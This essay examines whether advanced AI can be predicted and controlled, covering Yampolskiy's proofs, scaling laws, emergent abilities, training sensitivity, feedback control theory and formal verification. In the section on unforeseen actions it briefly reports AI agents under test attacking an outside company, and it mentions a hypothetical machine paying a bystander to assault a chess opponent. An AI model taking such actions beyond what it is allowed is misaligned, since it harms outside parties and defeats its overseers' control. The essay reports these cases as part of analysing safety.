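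The principle matters to anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, knew how it scored positions and that it would choose moves that led towards winning. They could not have predicted its moves without being as good at chess as it was, so they had to approve the design based on how it chose them.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if an observer cannot imagine all of its possible strategies or say clearly what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a modern chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

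In the *strong* form, the agent uses facts that the observer does not know, and the observer would not recognise the winning strategy even after seeing it. Arbital gives the example of eleventh-century people trying to cool a house. They might think of running river water over its surfaces, and would understand the idea if someone else suggested it. But they would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

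### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if its final goals are known. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
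2. That person could make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so this is a contradiction, and nobody can predict its decisions.

The proof works best against someone who claims to predict every decision without help. In chess, a person who could name Deep Blue's move in any position would be at least as strong as Deep Blue. But the contradiction disappears if the predictor is sometimes wrong. A player who predicts each of a champion's moves with a probability of 90% will be right about 36 moves out of 40 on average. She is still the weaker player, because if she plays the moves she would have predicted, any of the other four could lose her the game.

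Yampolskiy acknowledges that unpredictability does not rule out statistical forecasts that are better than random, and only limits how good they can be. His proof does not establish where that limit lies, so it is compatible with a forecaster who is right 99% of the time.

Step 2 also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it, but people often predict decisions from habits or announcements. A chess fan who knows that a grandmaster has opened his last fifty games with the same move can predict his next opening without knowing why the move is good. If he tells her his plan, she can predict more. But she is relying on his thinking, so she cannot use the same method for a position he has never faced. Predicting a decision shows that the predictor is as capable as the agent only if she works out the decision herself.

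A chess player whose king is in check may have only one legal move, which any beginner can predict. A move can also be forced in the weaker sense that every alternative is much worse, but this helps only a predictor who can see that the alternatives are worse. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, looks for positions where the best move is far better than any other but seems terrible at first glance. A strong program will almost certainly play that move, but a weak player would probably predict a different one.

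### Running a copy

Arbital's version of Vinge's principle applies only to predictions made "without machine aid". A reader's comment on the page points out that a person could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by carrying out all its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so someone who took one second over each would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. The restriction matters because another computer could do the calculations fast enough.

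Someone who has a copy of the program can predict its move by running the copy in advance with the same inputs and the same random numbers. The prediction will be correct even though the person is no smarter than before and the program still meets Yampolskiy's definition of superintelligence. His proof therefore applies only to people who predict without a computer. He also cites Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, but neither stops anyone from running a particular program to see what it does.

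Predicting an agent by running a copy of it requires knowing what information the agent will receive. A copy of a chess program can show how the program would reply to a given position, but to predict its twentieth move, one must know its opponent's first nineteen. An agent that acts in the outside world receives far more information, much of which nobody can supply in advance. The copy must also finish before the original acts, so it needs a head start or a faster machine.

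The machine must also be of a suitable kind. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in the email *Re: The Singularity* (1998) that perhaps no ordinary computer that could exist in the universe could simulate a modest quantum computer. A second quantum computer could run the same program, but if the program's output is partly random, the two could still give different answers. Nielsen did not think this kind of incomprehensibility mattered to the debate about Vinge.

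An observer with a program, its inputs and a fast enough machine can eliminate Vingean uncertainty about the program's next action, and Laplace's demon would never have it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, made a similar point in another email, *Re: Black Goo* (1997). He argued that if a singularity is the point beyond which prediction becomes meaningless, it exists for some observers and not for others. This limit on prediction is permanent only for observers who can never get enough computing power or the right inputs.

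### More than one kind of intelligence

In his proof, Yampolskiy ranks minds on a single scale, with the superintelligence above every person. But ability usually varies between domains. A program that beats everyone at chess may be unable to do anything else, and its behaviour outside the game is easy to predict.

Even an agent that was better than people at everything difficult would have no advantage in domains simple enough for people to master. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The human may not know which of several equally good squares the perfect player will choose, but the choice doesn't affect the result. Arbital warns, however, that the agent may have options outside the game. For example, a machine that could get onto the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

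An agent need not be more intelligent than people to surprise them, since a program that is less competent overall may search among options they rarely consider. Yampolskiy suggests estimating the amount of surprise from the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This rule fails for a random player, whose individual moves are as hard to predict as a champion's. Surprising actions are a good sign of intelligence only when they also succeed.

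### What physics, economics and values rule out

Bostrom and Nielsen both replied to Vinge's "opaque wall" in 1998, and Yampolskiy quotes them at length. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. Forecasts might become much less reliable, but people could still exclude some possibilities, starting with those that the laws of physics forbid, such as faster-than-light signals. An agent cannot do something impossible, however intelligent it is, and a less intelligent observer can know that it will fail.

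People can most reliably rule out what an agent could do in domains they understand well. Chemists know why no ordinary chemical reaction turns lead into gold, so they can expect a superintelligence to fail to do it with one too. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have repeatedly discovered surprising ways to influence each other, so nobody can confidently list what a superintelligence could not persuade people to do.

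The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the physics of energy production is so well understood that whatever a superintelligence built would probably be something humans had at least considered. This is plausible for the source of the energy, since there are few candidates, but less convincing for the design of the machines. People in the eleventh century, for example, knew that water could cool a house but could not have anticipated the air conditioner.

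Bostrom predicted more specifically that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the maximum speed, but whether the superintelligence would expand at all depends on what it wants. He also thought that if several independent agents competed, one could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. For instance, an agent that wasted its resources would tend to lose them to others. But this argument requires competition, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one dominant agent.

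His most ambitious argument was that the people who create a superintelligence would probably be able to influence its values, and that it could then use advanced technology to make the world conform to them. Forecasters could therefore list the values its creators might plausibly have, and predict that the world would settle into a state that satisfies one of them as fully as possible. This reverses Vinge's conclusion, because greater ability makes the final state easier to predict.

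But it may be hard to work out what world even a simply stated value would lead to. Someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted as much happiness as possible would still not know what arrangement of matter would produce it. The argument also assumes that the creators succeed in giving the system the values they intend. If they fail, a forecast based on their own values will be wrong, and the error will be larger for a more capable system.

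### Knowing the goal and knowing the ability

Yudkowsky gave the conditions for predicting a result in his example of a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He does not even need to know where the journey starts. He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. In symbols,

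$$P(\text{arrival})\ge P(\text{wants to})\times P(\text{can}\mid\text{wants to})$$

If a passenger is 95% sure of his friend's driving and 95% sure that the friend wants to help, he can be at least 90% sure of arriving. If he is certain of the friend's driving but only 50% sure that the friend wants to help, that lower bound falls to 50%.

More ability makes a result easier to predict only when the agent's goal is known. An observer who does not know the goal may become less certain about the future as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose an agent has one of five goals, all equally likely, and each would lead to a different result. If the agent can achieve whatever it wants, the observer has 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the result. If it can achieve nothing, its goal does not affect the result and adds no uncertainty.

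In chess, the rules set the goal, and a long record of games gives evidence of a player's ability. Whether that ability is enough to predict a win depends on the opponent. Kasparov would almost certainly beat an amateur, but his result against an equally strong player is harder to predict, even though both players' goals are known. Outside games, people often know less about both the goal and the ability. Yampolskiy notes that the goal of a real system may be known only in vague terms, such as to "make the world better".

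Some predictions about an agent can be made without knowing its final goal. If people found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Agents with very different goals may need energy, materials and information, so an observer might expect a capable agent to seek them. But an agent whose only goal was to switch itself off would have little use for most such intermediate goals, so Yampolskiy's claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same ones is too strong.

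Even when both conditions hold, the predicted result is a broad category. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions. The passenger who is sure of reaching the airport may not know whether his friend will break the speed limit. Yampolskiy points out that any desirable state can be reached by many paths, most of which have harmful side effects. Predicting that an agent will reach its goal does not show which path it will take, and the path may matter more than the goal to the people it affects.

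Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe because it is unpredictable, though people can still make it safer. His proof does not establish that complete safety is impossible. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can make sure that it never plays an illegal one. Similarly, ruling out a harmful kind of action does not require predicting exactly what a system will do.

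### Unforeseen and unforeseeable actions

Much of the evidence that AI is unpredictable comes from cases where a system did something its developers had not expected. Yampolskiy refers to two surveys of such cases, one about programs that evolve by trial and error and another about narrow AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked an outside company, Hugging Face.

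An action that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. The developers may not have looked for it, or they may have lacked records from earlier tests that would have made it seem likely. They may also have foreseen the kind of action without knowing when it would happen or what form it would take. To test whether such actions can be predicted, researchers could give informed outsiders the system's goals, its test records and a copy to experiment with, then ask them to assign probabilities to possible actions before the next test. If good forecasters kept missing the same kind of action even with this help, that would be evidence of a limit on prediction, though a better method might still remove it.

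## Predictable trends and unpredictable results in machine learning

The developers of an AI system can often predict its average error before they build it, though they may not know what it will be able to do. A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Training usually starts from random weights. A computer runs the model on a batch of text, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

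The usual measure of error is the *loss*, which for one token is

$$L=-\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if the probability is one tenth, the loss is 2.3. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

A *scaling law* describes how the average loss falls as developers add parameters, data or computing power. In its simplest form it is a power law,

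$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, and developers estimate the constants *N*₀ and *a* from small models. If *a* is 0.1, every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by 21%, whether the model grows from one million parameters to ten million or from ten billion to a hundred billion. This lets a company estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it. The law holds only if the data and computing power grow too, and the loss cannot fall below a floor, because even a perfect model could not predict every word that people write.

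Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a predictable loss does not make particular abilities predictable. Their examples include three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

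Such a jump barely affects the average loss, because any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does. Suppose sums account for one token in a million and the loss on them falls from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

### How a smooth trend can look like a jump

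Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it but smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". This rules out only that method of prediction, which may fail because of how researchers measure performance.

If a task has fifty steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^50.

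| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 49 | 36% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of a 50-step task rises from 95% to 99%, it gets only two more steps right on average, but its success rate on the whole task rises from 8% to 61%. A small test can make the change look even more sudden. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model that gets 90% of the steps right has about a 60% chance of scoring zero, so it may seem to lack the ability.

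Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains most reported jumps. They gave four GPT-3 models arithmetic problems and scored the same answers in two ways. Performance jumped when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits instead. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on the strict measure. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. For one family of models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which meteorologists also use.

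However, people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A customer who needs a working program gains little from one that is 98% correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump, in which case the smoothness they find is partly a product of hindsight.

Even a good forecast of the smooth measure may not be precise enough to predict how many long tasks a model will complete. A predicted success rate of 95% to 99% per step implies that the model will complete between 8% and 61% of the fifty-step tasks. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish a long task despite many wrong steps.

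Some jumps remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at intermediate stages of training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer all started to improve only after the loss fell below a certain value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this and later evidence and concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

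### Training the same model hundreds of times

Graphs of performance against size usually show one training run at each size. As with a single Pólya urn or flask of bacteria, one run cannot show how much of the result was chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which are numbers that determine the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

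At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of runs that mostly succeeded and one of runs that mostly failed. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see either steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. But the share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common result switches from failure to success, even though the probability of success has risen by only 20 percentage points.

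The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the choice of measure did not create them. The smallest models never succeeded with any seed, so there was also a real threshold, but it was at a much smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded.

Repeating this with large language models would cost too much. Instead, Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with half a billion parameters, replaced the weights of its last layers with random ones, and trained it further using 80 different random seeds. When a tenth of the new training text came from a multiple-choice exam, some runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When more than a fifth came from the exam, all 80 runs reached about 25% or better. These results are good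 evidence that chance can produce apparent jumps, but they don't establish how often this happens when companies train large models from scratch.

### Forecasting scores on particular tests

Researchers disagree about how well scaling predicts performance on specific tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was noisy, or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, performance followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that used a different number of answer choices.

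Lourie and colleagues say that their conclusion applies to current practice and that better techniques might overcome the problem. Some later results support this. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple and fitted accuracy directly to the amount of computing used in training:

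$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *Q* is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, *C* is the amount of computation, and *A* and α are constants for each test. If accuracy is 30% and α is 0.2, ten times as much computation raises it to 47%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 62%. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict larger ones trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve tests was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

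But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance. It therefore doesn't help predict results on tasks where every small model scores near zero, which are the tasks where abilities seem to appear without warning.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that fail. They made each test easier by giving hints, for example by showing the model part of a correct solution. With enough help, even weak models solved some problems, and accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint. A simplified version of their formula is

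$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}$$

where *C* is the scale of the model (the logarithm of its training computation or its number of parameters), *H* is the amount of help, and the β's are constants. The version they used also allows for a minimum and a maximum accuracy. They fitted it to small models with various hints, then set *H* to zero to predict how a large model would do without help.

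One forecast covered a model trained with a thousand times more computation than any used to fit the formula. The model scored 25.9% on school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within three points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

These results weaken the claim that abilities that small models lack can't be predicted. But van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts in hindsight, and they chose the shape of their curve after seeing how accuracy varied across whole model families, including the largest models. Their main results also exclude cases where every model in a family scored above zero without help, so they come from tests where the standard method was likely to do badly. Their method also needs hints from a reference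 answer or a stronger model, which may not exist for an ability that no system has yet.

### Changing a single weight

Small accidents in training may also affect a model in ways that its average performance does not reveal. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive training is to tiny changes. Most of their experiments used small image classifiers, which learned to sort photographs into categories such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. The procedure was as follows:

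1. Start training a network, and stop at a chosen moment.
2. Make two copies and change the weights of one very slightly.
3. Finish training both copies on the same images in the same order, with every other source of randomness removed.
4. Compare the finished networks.

Altering even a single weight at the start of training was enough to make two copies of a neural network diverge reliably, though both still learned the task about equally well. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training, and halfway through, only very large changes had a measurable effect.

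Kwok and colleagues used four measures of divergence. The simplest is the distance between the two sets of weights. The second is the *loss barrier*, which measures what happens when one blends the two networks by averaging their weights in different proportions:

$$B=\max_{0\le s\le 1}\Big[\ell\big(s\theta+(1-s)\theta'\big)-s\,\ell(\theta)-(1-s)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights, ℓ is the loss, and *s* is the share of the first network in the blend. If the blends work as well as the originals, the barrier is about zero, and the networks are versions of the same solution. A high barrier means the blends perform badly. The third measure is the same barrier after matching the neurons of the two networks, and the fourth compares the two networks' internal signals for the same images.

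Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, so no Lyapunov exponent can describe their growth, although Kwok and colleagues call the early phase chaotic. Early training is more like the Pólya urn, where the first draws matter most, than like the doubling map, which is equally sensitive at every step.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in two image classifiers. They added a perturbation of size 10^−7 at different points in training. In one network, large barriers appeared only if they added it within about the first 2,500 training steps. In the other, the sensitive phase seemed to end after 100 to 500 steps. Both networks kept learning afterwards, but within a narrower range of possible changes.

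Networks that have already learned one task are usually far more stable when they learn another. But Kwok and colleagues found that longer initial training made later training less stable for some language models.

### Do different weights mean different behaviour?

Two networks can have different weights and still behave identically. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, rearranges many of the weights but doesn't change the network's output for any input. A large distance between two networks' weights is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently.

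Kwok and colleagues therefore matched up the neurons before measuring the barrier again. The matching did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. However, the method finds only an approximate match, and a better match might have lowered the barrier. The copies' internal signals also differed, especially where the barriers were higher.

Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they compared the networks' answers. When the perturbation came early, the trained networks disagreed about many test images. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that two separately trained networks disagree on a share of images roughly equal to their error rate. Two classifiers that are each 92% accurate would then give different answers on about 8% of images. Someone who had trained one of them could predict the other's accuracy, but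 not exactly which images it would get wrong.

These differences may not matter much for a photo-sorting program. They matter more when performance on familiar examples is a poor guide to performance on new ones. When models had to add longer numbers than those they had practised on, for example, whether a model could do this at all could depend on the seed. Neither study of tiny perturbations tested whether such perturbations can cause differences this large in a chatbot or affect how a model treats people.

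### Forecasts of the whole field

Progress across the field can also look smooth when averaged. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before answering. Models that do not do this improved by only 6 points a year.

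The trend is less reliable over shorter periods. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 three months later, a gain of six points. The next model to set a record, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came more than three months after o1 and scored only two points higher. Some of this variation may be measurement error, since the 90% range for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138.

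Forecasters can be wrong about the overall trend as well as about particular models, because the trend itself can change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Someone who extended the old trend for two years from that date would have predicted a gain of 16 points, while the new rate gives 30, a difference of about one year's progress at the new rate.

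### Which surprises could better forecasts prevent?

Many of these surprises can be avoided. More test problems can reveal an ability that a small test misses, and hints can provide evidence from models that would otherwise score zero. A better formula may help where a standard one fails. For example, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the training records of earlier models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

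Differences between random seeds are harder to remove. A forecaster who has seen many runs can estimate the probability that the next one will succeed, but hundreds of runs of a large model are too expensive. Someone with the same code, data, seed and machine could learn a run's exact result by carrying it out first, but this takes as much computation as the original run. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, so the sensitivity of training is not yet a proven example of structural unpredictability. Developers can still test a finished model directly, even if they could not predict how it would turn out.

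Users can type anything into a finished model, so no finite test can cover every input. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but Ganguli and colleagues report that players found ways to make it discuss any topic. The developers could have discovered this by trying the right inputs. Many scaling laws are based on the computation used for a model's main training, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that changes developers make after that training can substantially alter performance without changing the amount of computation used for it.

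Changes of method are the most plausible structural limit on prediction. The index began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived, and scaling laws fitted to earlier models had no term for a technique nobody had yet developed. Popper's argument about new knowledge applies to the details of such a technique, but a forecaster in 2020 could still have expected someone to find a better way to train models and widened the range of possible growth rates to allow for it.

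## Whether control requires prediction

Unpredictability limits control only if controlling an outcome requires predicting it. A golfer who wants a hole in one has to judge almost exactly how the ball will fly, because he cannot correct the shot after hitting it. A driver can stay in her lane without knowing when gusts will push the car sideways. A health service that vaccinates a town reduces the number of people who fall ill without knowing who would have caught the disease. The golfer wants one exact outcome, the driver wants to keep a system within bounds, and the health service wants to change probabilities.

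A golfer needs a precise forecast only if he has a single shot. With eight shots, a competent golfer can almost always get the ball into the hole, because he sees where each shot lands before he plays the next. This is *feedback control*, which means steering by repeated measurement and correction instead of a single forecast.

### Correcting an error that doubles

Suppose a machine should stay at position 0, but any error in its position doubles at every step. An error of 0.001 grows to 1.024 after ten steps. If the machine's range of movement is about 1, someone who knows its starting position only to within 0.001 cannot usefully forecast its position ten steps later.

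Now suppose that an operator measures the position to within 0.001 at every step and moves the machine back by the measured amount. If *x* is the true position and *m* is the measurement, then

$$x_{n+1}=2(x_n-m_n),\qquad |x_n-m_n|\le 0.001$$

and the machine is never more than 0.002 from 0. This is as true after a million steps as after one. Each correction removes all of the existing error except the latest measurement error, which has only one step in which to double.

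The operator still has to predict what a correction will do, but only roughly. If the machine moves 80% as far as the operator intends, it still stays within about 0.0027 of 0. If it moves less than half as far as intended, the error grows despite the corrections.

### How much information a controller needs

The operator needs only one bit of information at each step. The machine is somewhere between −0.002 and 0.002, so a measurement to within 0.001 just has to show which half of that range it is in.

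The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum for any linear system, meaning one in which an error twice as large has effects twice as large. The system's eigenvalues, written λ, are the factors by which it multiplies errors in different directions at each step. An eigenvalue is unstable if its size is greater than 1. To stabilise the system, a controller must receive information at a rate *R*, in bits per step, that satisfies

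$$R>\sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i|$$

For the machine, the sum is log₂ 2, or one bit a step. If errors doubled in one direction, grew by half in another and shrank in a third, the sum would be about 1.6 bits. The rate must exceed the sum because real systems are subject to disturbances. At exactly one bit a step, each message halves the range of possible positions and the next step doubles it, so every disturbance leaves the range a little wider.

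Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, calculated how many different messages a controller must be able to receive at each step. If errors grow by a factor of *a* per step, the controller needs *a* rounded down, plus one. An error that doubles therefore requires three possible messages, such as "left", "middle" and "right". If the number of possible messages can vary from step to step, an average of just over one bit per step is enough for that error.

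When errors grow by a factor of less than 2 at each step, the controller only needs to know which side of the target the system is on, so two possible messages are enough. Suppose that errors grow by half at each step and that disturbances add up to 0.001. If the system is within a distance *C* of its target, the controller moves it towards the target by *C*/2. The system is then within *C*/2 of the target, and after the next step within 0.75*C* + 0.001. Repeating this brings the limit down towards 0.004 without anyone measuring the size of the error. To cope with rare, much larger disturbances, the controller in Kostina and colleagues' method regularly checks that the system is still within its expected range. If it is not, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again.

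If a machine's error doubles at every step, forecasting that error 1,000 steps ahead would require about 1,000 extra bits of precision in the starting measurement, or one part in 10^301. Controlling the machine for 1,000 steps takes about as many bits in total, but the operator receives them gradually and never needs a very precise measurement.

The theorem does not apply directly to nonlinear systems, which include all chaotic ones. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), holding a nonlinear system at a point and keeping it within a region are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods solve both for linear systems. Lyapunov exponents suggest a comparable rate for chaotic systems, but this rate is not necessarily the minimum, according to *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic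 Interaction* (2026).

### Steering chaos with small nudges

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that chaos can make a system easier to steer. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many cycles that it would repeat forever if it landed on one exactly. The doubling map, for example, takes 1/3 to 2/3 and 2/3 back to 1/3. The cycles are unstable, so a number slightly different from 1/3 soon moves away, but the system keeps coming close to each of them by chance. The method uses these visits:

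1. Record one measurable quantity over time and look for cycles that the system almost repeats. This does not require knowing the system's equations.
2. Choose the cycle that gives the best performance. Estimate from the record how quickly the system leaves it, and how far the cycle shifts when an adjustable setting changes slightly.
3. Leave the system alone until it passes close to the cycle.
4. Change the setting slightly at each pass, so that the system's own motion carries it back.

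In the simplest case, the target is a single point and the system moves along a line. The change in the setting is then

$$p=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}\cdot\frac{d}{g}$$

where *d* is the system's distance from the target, λ is the factor by which that distance grows at each step, and *g* is how far the target shifts per unit of *p*. If λ is 2 and the system is 0.001 above its target, the controller shifts the target up by 0.002. The system is now 0.001 below the shifted target. That gap doubles to 0.002, which puts the system exactly where the original target was, and the controller can return the setting to normal.

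Smaller nudges mean a longer wait. If the nudges can correct errors of at most 0.001 in the doubling map, the controller waits about 500 steps on average for a number that close to 1/3 or 2/3. Nudges a tenth as large would need about ten times the wait. Ott and colleagues calculated that the wait grows even faster as the nudges shrink in the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional test system. Noise can also knock the system off its cycle, after which it wanders until it happens to return. The method works only if this is rare.

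*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) describes the first experiment to confirm the method, which physicists carried out in 1990 with a thin metal ribbon whose stiffness depends on the magnetic field around it. The 10 cm ribbon stood upright with its lower end fixed. An oscillating magnetic field made it sway chaotically, and a light sensor measured its position once per oscillation. By making small changes to the steady part of the field, never exceeding 9%, the physicists kept the ribbon repeating the same movement for more than 200,000 oscillations, or about 64 hours. They also held it in a cycle that took two oscillations to repeat.

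Nobody could have forecast the free ribbon's movements 64 hours ahead, but they were easy to predict once the physicists controlled it. In this case, control produced predictability instead of requiring it. The method can only select from motions that the system already contains, and it needs frequent measurements and an adjustable setting. Boccaletti and colleagues noted in 2000 that controlling patterns that extend through space, such as those in turbulent flows, was still an open problem.

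### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described a limit on every controller in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose that nine disturbances can affect a system, that a controller has three possible responses, and that each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance. Any one outcome can then occur for at most three of the disturbances, once with each response. The nine disturbances must therefore lead to at least three different outcomes, whichever responses the controller chooses.

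This is the *law of requisite variety*. Measuring variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities gives

$$V_{\text{outcomes}}\ge V_{\text{disturbances}}-V_{\text{responses}}$$

A system's own inertia can reduce the variety further. Thick walls, for example, smooth out changes in temperature without any response from a heater. *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a term for this from the right-hand side. Ashby emphasised that no invention could overcome the law, because it is a fact about how one can arrange outcomes in a table and does not depend on the properties of matter.

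How much Ashby's law of requisite variety restricts a controller depends on how many outcomes are acceptable. A controller with three responses to nine disturbances can narrow the outcomes to three at best, so it cannot guarantee one exact outcome. But if all three are harmless, it can keep the system safe every time.

Ashby applied the law to dictators and wrote that Hitler's control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". This may be right about how much one man can take in and decide himself, but a dictator whose subordinates share his aims can also use their capacity.

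Another of Ashby's arguments applies only to feedback. A controller that gets its information about disturbances from the errors they cause would get none if the error were always zero, so it cannot hold the error at exactly zero. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes this as part of its evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. The argument rules out perfect control by feedback alone, but it allows an error that never exceeds 0.002.

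Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which states that a regulator as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it, and that they cannot. However, the theorem describes the best possible regulator, and a much cruder one may be good enough. A thermostat, for example, only compares the room's temperature with its setting.

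### Proving what a program will never do

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that could check every program for a given kind of behaviour. But an engineer usually needs to prove something about only one program, and can write it so that the proof is easy. Suppose a program sets a heater's power, as a percentage, by a method nobody fully understands. Its last line replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 100 with 100. Whatever the rest of the program does, it can never output 150, and the engineer can prove this without predicting any particular output.

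Engineers have proved far more than this about seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet a detailed mathematical specification. The proof implies, for example, that the kernel never crashes. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly, that the compiler translated the C code faithfully, and that some parts outside the proof, including 600 lines of lower-level code and the start-up code, were correct. The proof also could not show that the specification described what users wanted.

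Yampolskiy quotes Klein's remark that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. The remark is right unless something limits the system's behaviour, as the last line of the heater program does.

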